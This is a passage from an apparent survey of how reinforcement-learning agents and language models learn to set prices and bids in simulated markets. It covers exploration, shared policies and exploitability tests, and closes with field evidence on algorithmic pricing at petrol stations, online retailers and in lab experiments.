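Tayeen and colleagues also trained one router alone, then trained it again while a second router was learning too. The first router's rewards were lower and less steady the second time. The second router was both changing its policy and exploring at random, so this test doesn't separate the effects of the two.

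In the two-price market, a rival's exploration can make it much harder for a seller to learn which price earns more, even if the rival's policy never changes. Suppose the rival normally charges 1.93 but picks a price at random in 20 percent of periods, so it charges 1.47 in 10 percent of all periods. The seller then earns 0.353 on average by charging 1.47 and 0.316 by charging 1.93. Its profit varies so much from period to period that it needs about 17 tries at each price before the difference in average profit is twice the standard error. If the rival never explored, one try at each would be enough. A seller that remembers past prices has to repeat these tries in every state, ideally before its rival's policy changes.

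Noise can also bias what agents learn. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained pairs of Q-learners to trade an asset whose value they know, alongside other traders who place random orders. The random orders move the price, which affects a learner's profit in proportion to the size of its own order, so large orders have the most variable profits. A learner soon corrects its estimate of an order that looks better than it is, because it keeps placing that order, but if bad luck makes a large order look unprofitable, it stops placing the order and never corrects the estimate.

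The learners ended up trading too cautiously. Their trading was 86 percent of the way from the competitive level to the level that would maximise their joint profit. This looks like collusion, but the threat of retaliation can't explain it. When one learner traded more for a single period, the other didn't react, and the first gained 23 percent of a period's Nash profit. Learners that gave no weight to future profit traded even less. The excess caution disappeared when the learners also updated their estimates for orders they hadn't placed. The noise in this experiment came from the other traders, but a rival's exploratory orders would move the price in the same way.

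### Exploration that ends too early

If an agent stops exploring while its rivals are still changing, it may keep a policy that suited their earlier behaviour. In Fernández Vicente's simulated exchange, a market maker eventually acts at random in only 1 percent of steps, choosing among 605 actions. It then tries each action at random about once in 60,000 steps, so if it is losing money by then, it may take a long time to find better quotes.

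Tran and Yu trained small language models, which choose a price by writing it as text, against a rival that follows a fixed script. This let them study exploration separately from changes in a rival's policy. The rival charges the monopoly price but cuts it by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. If the model responds to a cut with a price war, charging well below the Nash price for one period, the rival stops cutting for ten periods. Over a 16-period game, a model that responded to every cut this way would earn 5 percent more than one that matched the cuts.

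None of the nine models trained with the main method learned to start price wars. Each had responded to about 40,000 cuts but had tried a war only 5 to 23 times. Most learned to match the cuts, which paid off immediately because the rival then returned to the monopoly price. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price at random, did learn to start wars in 49 of 50 runs, but they had three million periods of experience. With a budget closer to that of the language models, they learned to do so in only one of 50 runs.

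The training method made it harder for the models to break a habit. It runs eight copies of the same situation and gives each action credit for how much its later profit exceeds the group's average. Once all eight copies act alike, every action gets zero credit and learning stops, even if a better action exists. This is only part of the explanation, since models trained with PPO, which doesn't depend on differences within a group, also rarely tried a price war.

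Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the models' responses with a price war and trained the models as though they had chosen it. All four models learned to start wars, which made up 30 to 58 percent of their own responses by the end. Profit rose from about 1.30 to 1.40 times the Nash level. But three of the four started wars mostly in situations like those where Tran and Yu had inserted the wars, such as after a cut from the monopoly price.

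A firm could use this remedy without access to its rivals, but it would have to know which neglected action was worth trying. When Tran and Yu forced random prices instead, two of three models learned to start price wars, and only late in training.

### Actions that barely affect the reward

A learner can also fail because its choices do not affect its profit. Pan and colleagues found many such learners in a simulation of the British real-time electricity market, which corrects a production schedule fixed the day before. The corrections are small, with half below 214 megawatts, compared with average demand of 27,730.

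The simulation has 66 generators, and each one chooses a markup between 1 (offering electricity at cost) and 2 (asking for twice its cost). The schedule uses 30 of them and leaves the other 36 switched off. Pan and colleagues compared four types of learner, which used either PPO or soft actor-critic and either one network for all generators or a separate network for each. They trained each type with three seeds.

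At the start of training, the average markup of the 30 running generators was between 1.48 and 1.61, depending on the type of learner. The table shows their average markup at the end of training and how much the markup changed for the generators that never ran.

| Learner | Final markup of running generators | Markup of idle generators, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, shared network | 1.04 | 1.52, 1.03 |
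| PPO, separate networks | 1.24 | 1.48, 1.49 |
| Soft actor-critic, shared network | 1.40 | 1.57, 1.47 |
| Soft actor-critic, separate networks | 1.39 | 1.50, 1.51 |

An idle generator's markup has no effect on its profit, so its rewards don't show which markup is best. With separate networks, the idle generators' markups stayed almost exactly where the random starting weights had put them. Some running generators were in a similar position because their output didn't depend on their bids. The others lost output to competitors when they bid higher, so they learned to bid closer to cost.

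Three of the four types of learner earned more in total than generators that always bid at cost. Pan and colleagues traced the gain to the untrained networks, not to a learned strategy. These networks already gave the generators different markups, which changed which generators produced electricity and raised their combined profit. Training only moved the markups back toward cost. Differences between learners can therefore come from their random starting weights and persist because nothing in training corrects them.

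The day-ahead market, which sets the production schedule, had a similar problem. All four types of learner ended with an average markup near 1.5, the middle of the permitted range and close to where untrained networks start. The 14 nuclear generators run so cheaply that they almost never set the market price. A single nuclear generator can't move the price by raising its own markup, although all the generators would profit if they raised theirs together.

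This gap between individual and joint gains was especially large in the market for reserve capacity, where generators earn money for being ready to produce at short notice. If one generator raised its asking price to £150 per megawatt-hour while the others bid at cost, it gained at most £80,000 a day. If all 66 did so, they gained £9.05 million a day in total. None of the four types of learner achieved the joint gain, and none earned more than its own untrained network.

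In a fifth market, where a grid operator pays battery owners to relieve overloaded lines, a higher price can be profitable but hard to reach. An owner that raises its price slightly above the minimum loses business to cheaper competitors. In two of the configurations that Pan and colleagues tested, the owner's profit did not exceed its starting level again until the price reached about 3.2 times the minimum. A learner that changes its price in small steps would lose profit before reaching that price, and would lower its price again.

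### Flat learning curves

A learning curve can level off even when training has not worked, although researchers often take levelling off as a sign of success. Tran and Yu found an example when they trained a small language model to set prices against a copy of itself in the standard market of Calvano and colleagues, where each product costs 1 to make and the Nash price is 1.47. The model quickly settled on cost plus 0.50, and all but 2 of its 8,000 test prices were at that level. Each seller earned 1.05 times the Nash profit, so the result looked like ordinary competition.

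Tran and Yu then multiplied all the money amounts by ten, as if the market had switched currency. The product now cost 10 to make and the Nash price was about 14.73, but the model still charged 10.50, because it had learned to add a fixed 0.50 that worked in the original market rather than how to find a good price. Each seller attracted slightly more buyers than at the Nash price, 49 percent instead of 47, but its margin was about a tenth of the equilibrium margin, so profit fell to 0.11 times the Nash level.

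It hadn't learned to respond to its rival either. When Tran and Yu forced one copy to cut its price by 10 percent, the other didn't change its price. A larger model, also trained against a copy of itself, learned to add 0.50 too, but when the scale changed it mostly adjusted, adding about 4.04. The extreme failure therefore depends on the model as well as the training method.

A learner can level off far from the best strategy even when its rival never changes. In *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, Xu, Jing and Pan (2026) trained one generator against a rival with fixed bids so that they could calculate the highest possible profit. The generator submits ten prices for successive amounts of electricity, and each price must be at least as high as the one before. A neural network doesn't automatically produce prices in that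 order, so researchers often correct its output before submitting the bid.

These corrections can mislead the learner. Suppose the network produces prices of 30, 50 and 40, and a program sorts them into 30, 40 and 50. If the bid makes money, training makes the unsorted list more likely, even though other lists sort into the same bid. Another common correction raises any price lower than the one before it. Small changes to the original price then have no effect on the bid, so the learner gets no information about them.

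Xu and colleagues tried three such corrections, and profits rose quickly before levelling off 31 to 33 percent below the best possible. They also tested a format in which the network chooses the size of each price increase, so that every output is already a valid bid. Profits rose more slowly at first but ended only 3.3 percent below the best possible. Part of this advantage may come from the new format also letting the generator choose how much electricity to offer at each price, while the others used ten equal amounts. Co-learners did not cause profits to level off under the older formats.

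### Sharing one policy

Sharing a single policy among all the agents can steady training. One network then learns from every agent's experience, so with 66 generators it gets 66 times as much data per round. The agents also stop adapting to one another in different directions.

The drawback of a shared network is that what it learns from one agent also changes how agents in a different position behave. In the real-time electricity market, the idle generators had no reason to lower their markups, but the shared PPO network lowered them from 1.52 to 1.03 because the running generators had learned to bid closer to cost.

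A shared policy also makes it harder for agents to take on different roles. Pan and colleagues simulated 1,200 households that have solar panels and batteries and trade electricity with one another. A single household gains €1.13 a day if it charges its battery at midday, when electricity is cheap, and sells in the evening. As more households do the same, the midday price rises and the evening price falls. The gain disappears once somewhere between 210 and 240 households take part, and if all 1,200 do, each loses €1.25.

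It therefore pays for some households to store electricity and for others not to. Some households learned to store it when they had separate PPO networks, but none did when they shared one. The shared PPO policy still had the highest average profit of the four types of learner.

A shared policy can vary its behaviour if its inputs describe the agent it is acting for. In *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem*, Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2026) trained one PPO policy for all the traders in a simulated stock market. Its inputs included each trader's risk aversion, patience and quality of information. Patient traders tended to wait for good prices, while impatient ones accepted worse prices to trade immediately.

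Hashimoto and colleagues then retrained the policy, hiding one of these inputs at a time. Over five simulations, the traders' combined utility fell from 1,017 to 917 without the quality of information, 799 without risk aversion and 607 without patience. The traders' rewards also included penalties when there were few orders in the market or when the price strayed from the share's underlying value, so the traders weren't purely self-interested.

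A shared policy makes agents with no distinguishing traits behave alike in the same situation, which largely rules out the differences that research on unequal profits among identical agents is meant to explain. Independent firms also couldn't use this remedy, because they would have to pool their data and hand their decisions to a common system.

### Seeing what rivals do

Changes in a rival's policy disrupt an agent's learning less if the agent can observe the rival's action. *On Information Asymmetry in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tampubolon, Ceribasic and Boche, 2020) studies two Q-learners, one of which sees the other's current action before choosing its own. The informed agent keeps a separate estimate for each action its rival might take, so the immediate reward it expects from a given pair of actions no longer depends on how often the rival chooses each one.

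Tampubolon and colleagues proved that both agents' estimates converge under this arrangement, which isn't guaranteed for ordinary independent Q-learners. The resulting policies are close to a Nash equilibrium but not exactly at one, because the uninformed agent learns the best response to the policy its rival uses during training. That policy still includes some exploration, which the rival stops after training.

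Convergence doesn't make the agents' profits equal. In the entry game, the informed firm would learn to stay out whenever the other had entered. The uninformed firm would therefore learn that entering earns 2, and it would take the whole market and all the profit because it moves first.

Whether this remedy can be used depends on the market. Online shops can usually read each other's posted prices, but generators can't see their rivals' sealed bids before submitting their own. The extra information can also have unwanted effects. Conjeaud and colleagues found that sellers able to see each other's current prices could keep them high. In Oberle and colleagues' experiment, the best replacement was a market maker that had learned without seeing its rivals' quotes.

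Another approach is to give agents more information only during training. A central critic, like the one that evaluates the MADDPG sellers in Hazenberg and colleagues' supply-chain simulation, takes every agent's observations and actions as input. The average reward for a given combination of actions stays the same when a rival changes its policy, so the critic has a steadier quantity to learn. However, its estimates of future profit still depend on what the rivals do next.

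The MADDPG sellers' market shares fluctuated less than half as much as the independent DQN sellers', but the MADDPG sellers earned far less revenue. The two methods differ in more than the critic, including in how they explore, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

A central critic needs the private observations of every competitor. A firm could build one in its own simulator, where it controls all the sellers, but the resulting policy would be only as good as the firm's guesses about how real rivals behave.

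### Changing the pace of learning

Agents can also use a two-speed method, in which each agent keeps its policy fixed while it learns the best reply to the others, then changes its policy and starts again. Because the rivals' policies stay fixed during each learning phase, the usual single-agent guarantees apply again, at least approximately. Tampubolon and colleagues point out that these methods require more coordination than independent learning, because the agents have to agree on when to learn and when to change policies.

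Competitors have little reason to keep to such an agreement. When Deng, Schiffer and Bichler froze one seller's policy, the newcomer that was still learning earned far more. Every firm would therefore prefer its rivals to keep their policies fixed while it continues to adapt. A firm can slow its own learning unilaterally, but it may then fall behind.

Another option is for the replay buffer to give more weight to periods when the agent outperformed its rivals, so that profits earned when the whole market was doing well count for less. This would help to separate good decisions from favourable conditions, but the buffer would still give a high weight to successes against strategies that rivals have since abandoned.

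The method would also need data on rivals' profits, which a firm usually can't see, and it might teach the agent to get ahead of its rivals instead of earning as much as possible. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the market maker rewarded for its rival's losses earned slightly less than the one rewarded mainly for its own profit.

An agent can also keep several trained policies and switch among them. POW-dTS, a method from Fernández Vicente's thesis, selects and combines earlier policies using discounted Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each policy's performance from the range that past results make plausible, then favours the policy with the highest estimate. The agent therefore still occasionally tries policies for which it has little evidence.

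Discounting gives older results less weight. If each new session reduces the weight of earlier results by 10 percent, a result from 20 sessions ago counts for about 12 percent as much as the latest one. When familiar market conditions return, the agent can reuse a policy that suited them without relearning it.

This method needs only the agent's own rewards, so a real firm could use it. But trying out unpromising policies costs money, and all the stored policies may perform poorly against a new kind of rival. If several competitors switch policies this way, they make the market less predictable for each other.

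### Retraining one agent against the others

None of these remedies guarantees a good strategy, so researchers need to check the result. One way is to measure an agent's exploitability, which is how much it could gain by switching to a best response. In a complicated market, they can't calculate that response exactly, but they can estimate it by retraining one agent while the others' strategies stay fixed.

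Xu and colleagues simulated an electricity market with ten generators and transmission limits. The generators first trained together for 1,000 episodes using PPO, and average prices and profits levelled off after about 200. Xu and colleagues then froze nine generators, retrained the tenth with the same algorithm and compared its profits before and after on the same demand. They repeated this for each generator in turn.

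Four of the ten generators earned more after retraining, with gains of 0.02, 0.32, 0.44 and 1.27 percent. The other six earned less. Xu and colleagues counted their changes as zero, which gave an average gain of about 0.20 percent, and concluded that the generators were close to a Nash equilibrium.

Retraining failed to find the best response for the six generators whose profits fell, because a true best response can't earn less than the policy it replaces. One of the six lost 2.7 percent, more than twice the largest gain. Retraining might also have missed gains of a similar size, so the reported figures are best read as lower bounds on the possible gains. In the earlier test with a fixed rival, the same bidding format and algorithm fell about 3 to 4 percent short of the best possible profit, which suggests that the method can't reliably detect gains of around 1 percent.

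The check also uses the same algorithm and bidding format as the original training, so it may miss the same strategies. Oberle and colleagues' market maker, for example, missed a better policy when it was retrained starting from its existing policy. Retraining from several starting points with more than one algorithm would be a stronger test.

Tran and Yu trained a language model against a rival that always copied its last price, then paired the model with itself. Both copies charged 2.00, and each earned 0.333 per period, about 1.5 times the Nash profit. If one copy cut its price to 1.80, the other didn't respond, and the first earned 0.421, or 26 percent more. The model had learned not to cut prices because its training rival would match the cut, and it still avoided cuts when paired with a copy that wouldn't match them.

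Exploitability can also help explain why one agent earns less than another. The firm that stays out in the entry game earns less than its rival but couldn't gain by entering, so the difference in profit would remain even if both firms had learned perfectly. By contrast, a market maker that keeps losing money could do better if it were able to quote prices that no one would accept, because it would then lose nothing on new trades.

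## Evidence from firms and people that use pricing software

In real markets, researchers can usually see prices but not the software that sets them or the resulting profits. Two detailed field studies, one of German petrol stations and one of US online retailers, appeared before 2025 and use prices from 2016 to 2019.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

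In a summary with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) describe four measures of a station's pricing: how often it changes its price each day, how quickly it responds to competitors, and how strongly it reacts to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they use a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most. They count a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fall within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this standard, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

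When the changes happened is better evidence of adoption than the fact that two of them fell close together at any one station. If each station's four changes fell in random weeks over three years, about 27 percent of stations would have two that close together, unless the researchers first discarded weak changes. But random changes wouldn't cluster in the months when the software became available.

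Stations that adopt early may also differ from the rest, for example by having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters may pay for software for reasons unrelated to any one station. They estimate that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15 percent. This estimate would be biased if a brand changed something else at the same time, such as its pricing policy for all stations.

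Margins didn't rise at stations that adopted pricing software but had no local rival. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. The increase was almost 40 percent compared with markets where no station adopted it.

When only one of two stations adopted pricing software, the market's average margin didn't change, though one station's margin could have gained as much as the other's lost.

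Margins also don't account for sales volume. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38 percent, which implies a starting margin of about 8.4 cents. A station whose margin rose that much would earn no more than before if it lost 28 percent of its sales. Drivers are unlikely to buy that much less fuel overall, but one station could lose that share of its sales to the other.

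It is also unclear whether the software learned to keep margins high. After both stations adopted the software, each was more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. A fixed rule that matches price cuts would produce the same pattern. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which is better evidence of learning because a fixed rule should have worked sooner, but managers may have changed the settings during that year. A year is also far less than the tabular Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues would have needed, though commercial programs first train on past data and so have less to learn once in use.

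It is also not known whether competing stations used the same program. If they did, the vendor's design or shared data could explain the higher margins. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to carry out a census of petrol-pricing software.

### Retailers that change prices at different speeds

For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large US online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. The retailers that changed prices more often charged less for identical products. The figures below come from the 2021 version of the paper, which calls the retailers A to E.

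| Retailer | When it changes prices | Price compared with A | Same, for products that all five sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Any hour | – | – |
| B | Any hour | 7% higher | 16% higher |
| C | Once a day, early morning | 10% higher | 19% higher |
| D | Once a week, early Sunday | 28% higher | 36% higher |
| E | Once a week, early Sunday | 33% higher | 40% higher |

The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13 percent more often than usual, and B did so 34 percent more often.

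Brown and MacKay explain the price gap with a model in which both firms already know how buyers respond, so neither has to learn. In their example, two firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. Suppose a slow firm must keep its price for the whole period, while a fast firm can change its price at any moment. If the slow firm charges p, the fast firm earns the most by charging (1 + p)/2. The slow firm anticipates this and charges 1.50, so the fast firm charges 1.25.

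| Fast firm's speed | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as its rival | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice as fast | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Can change at any moment | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

In the last row, the fast firm earns 39 percent more than its rival. But the slow firm has no reason to catch up, because at equal speeds its profit would fall back to 1. Unequal profits can therefore last even when both firms have made their best available choice. The fast firm's advantage comes from changing prices more often, whereas some simulated Q-learners benefited from higher learning rates.

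Brown and MacKay estimated that the five retailers' profits were 10 percent higher than if all five had set prices at the same time. They did not observe profits, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of the larger model they fitted to the retailers' prices and market shares.

Speed may not explain the whole price gap either. In the two-firm example, the slow firm's price is never more than 20 percent above the fast firm's, and adding production costs would shrink that percentage. D and E charged 28 and 33 percent more than A. Different demand could widen the gap, but so could other differences between the retailers. Brown and MacKay compared small and large packs of the same drug to estimate shipping and distribution costs, and concluded that these costs weren't the main reason. Some retailers may also have customers who rarely compare prices, which would let them charge more and give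 them less reason to invest in fast software. These explanations are hard to separate with only five retailers.

### Online sellers that start using repricing tools

More recent field evidence suggests that pricing software can first lower prices and later raise them. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff (2026) found that online sellers cut their prices by about 17 percent when they started using repricing tools, and market prices fell by about 10 percent. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these strategies eventually raised market prices by 11.4 percent. If both changes happened in the same market, prices would end up close to where they started.

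Resetting makes prices cycle, much as they did among IBM's early pricebots. Fixed rules can produce such cycles, so constant price changes aren't evidence that any software is still learning. Musolff found that cycles were fairly rare, even in a sample of products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

Other researchers who study online sellers still have to guess which ones use pricing software. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) counts sellers as users if their prices are closely enough correlated with competitors' prices. With a correlation threshold of 0.3, this method counts an average of 31 percent of sellers as users. But it could wrongly include sellers who adjust prices by hand when wholesale costs change, and it would exclude a seller whose learning program had settled on a constant price.

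### People who design pricing algorithms

An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers can see every algorithm and every profit. For *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to act as sellers. They analysed 483 fixed pairs, made up of 966 of the 1,083 people who finished.

Each pair competes to sell one unit per period. Prices are whole numbers from 2 to 10, production costs nothing, and the seller with the lower price makes the sale, with a coin toss to break ties. Each person designs an algorithm by choosing a starting price, a rule for what to do after making a sale and a rule for what to do after losing one. The two algorithms then take turns changing their prices for 50 periods. Afterwards, both people see the results and can revise their algorithms before the next game. They play five games in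 all. The algorithms do not learn, so any learning happens when people revise them between games.

Each seller earns an average of 1 per period if both always charge the competitive price of 2, and 5 if both always charge 10. Six groups used different versions of the design page. In the table, tit-for-tat means matching the rival's price after losing a sale, and either matching it or keeping one's own price after making a sale.

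| What the design page offered | Average market price | Share of algorithms that were tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic controls only | 3.43 | 8.1% |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 6.5% |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 12.4% |
| Warning and a chatbot that favoured cooperation | 4.15 | 6.5% |
| Warning and three ready-made algorithms | 4.26 | 23.3% |
| Warning and one-click tit-for-tat | 5.28 | 40.0% |

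Every version with a warning raised prices significantly compared with the basic page, but the neutral chatbot didn't. Average prices showed no trend over the five games, although some pairs may have raised their prices while others lowered theirs.

Profits varied widely. Each person received a bonus of £1.50 per point of average profit in one randomly chosen game. The bonuses ranged from nothing to £13.38, so average profits per period in those games ranged from 0 to about 8.9, with a mean of about 2.1 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. Two sellers can't earn more than 10 per period between them, so the rival of the person who earned about 8.9 got at most about 1.1. Such a gap doesn't require a clever algorithm, since a seller that always charges 9 earns 9 per period against one that always charges 10, which earns nothing.

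This range combines differences within and between pairs. Within pairs, profits were most unequal in the group with both a warning and a chatbot, and most equal in the groups with ready-made algorithms. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that profits may have been unequal because chatbot use differed within pairs, but people chose whether to use the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

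The design page allows only 67,068 algorithms, so Hillenbrand and colleagues could calculate the best response to any rival exactly. The retraining tests in the previous section could only estimate it. Sellers in the chatbot groups at first earned only about half of what the best algorithm would have earned against the same rival. Poorly designed algorithms probably account for much of the inequality.

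This game does have unequal equilibria, however. In a few of them, the sellers undercut each other until one raises its price and the cycle starts again. In one such equilibrium, the seller that raises its price earns an average of 1.95 per period and its rival earns 3.17. In another, they earn 2.2 and 2.7. In the pair of IBM pricebots with unequal profits, the seller that restored the high price also earned less than its rival. People in the experiment rarely built cycling algorithms unless the page offered one ready-made.

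Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models design the algorithms. Across 75 pairs that covered every combination of five model configurations, the average price was 3.55, close to the price when people used the basic page. In the 15 pairs where both models reasoned at length before choosing, the average was 5.20.

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), Normann, Rulié and colleagues let participants decide whether to hand pricing over to an algorithm. Fewer did so over time, and participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. People outside the experiment can also override their software, so a firm that field researchers count as an adopter may have stopped using it or may use it only some of the time. However, Clark and Ershov note that, according to vendors, most customers let the software run on its own.

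In *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (2025), Hunold and Werner tested two algorithms that only recommend prices, using groups of three sellers. One algorithm lowered market prices, while the other widened the range of outcomes, including more collusive ones.

### Records that would settle the question

Researchers would need dated copies of each firm's pricing policy, as well as its prices, to tell a reinforcement learner from a fixed rule. They could give an old copy and a new one the same inputs. If the two copies set different prices, the policy has changed. If they set the same prices while the firm's actual prices kept moving, those movements came from changes in demand, costs or rivals' prices. The price records should also mark exploratory prices, so that researchers don't mistake a random test for a deliberate price cut.

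Staggered adoption would help separate the effect of the software from differences between firms. A vendor could introduce its program in different local markets on dates drawn by lottery, and researchers could use the markets still waiting as a comparison. Where two stations compete, the lottery could also decide which one starts first. If the early starters' profits rose more than their rivals' across many markets, starting first would be an advantage. If large gaps appeared but favoured the late starters just as often, researchers would have to explain them by chance or local conditions.

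All of this requires data on each firm's profits over the same months, including firms that don't adopt the software. Vendors already hold some of this data. Kalibrate, which sells fuel-pricing software, advertises one station whose sales volume fell by 2.2 percent while its profit rose by $587 a week, according to Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges*. A single station chosen for marketing isn't evidence of a typical gain, and the example omits nearby stations' profits.
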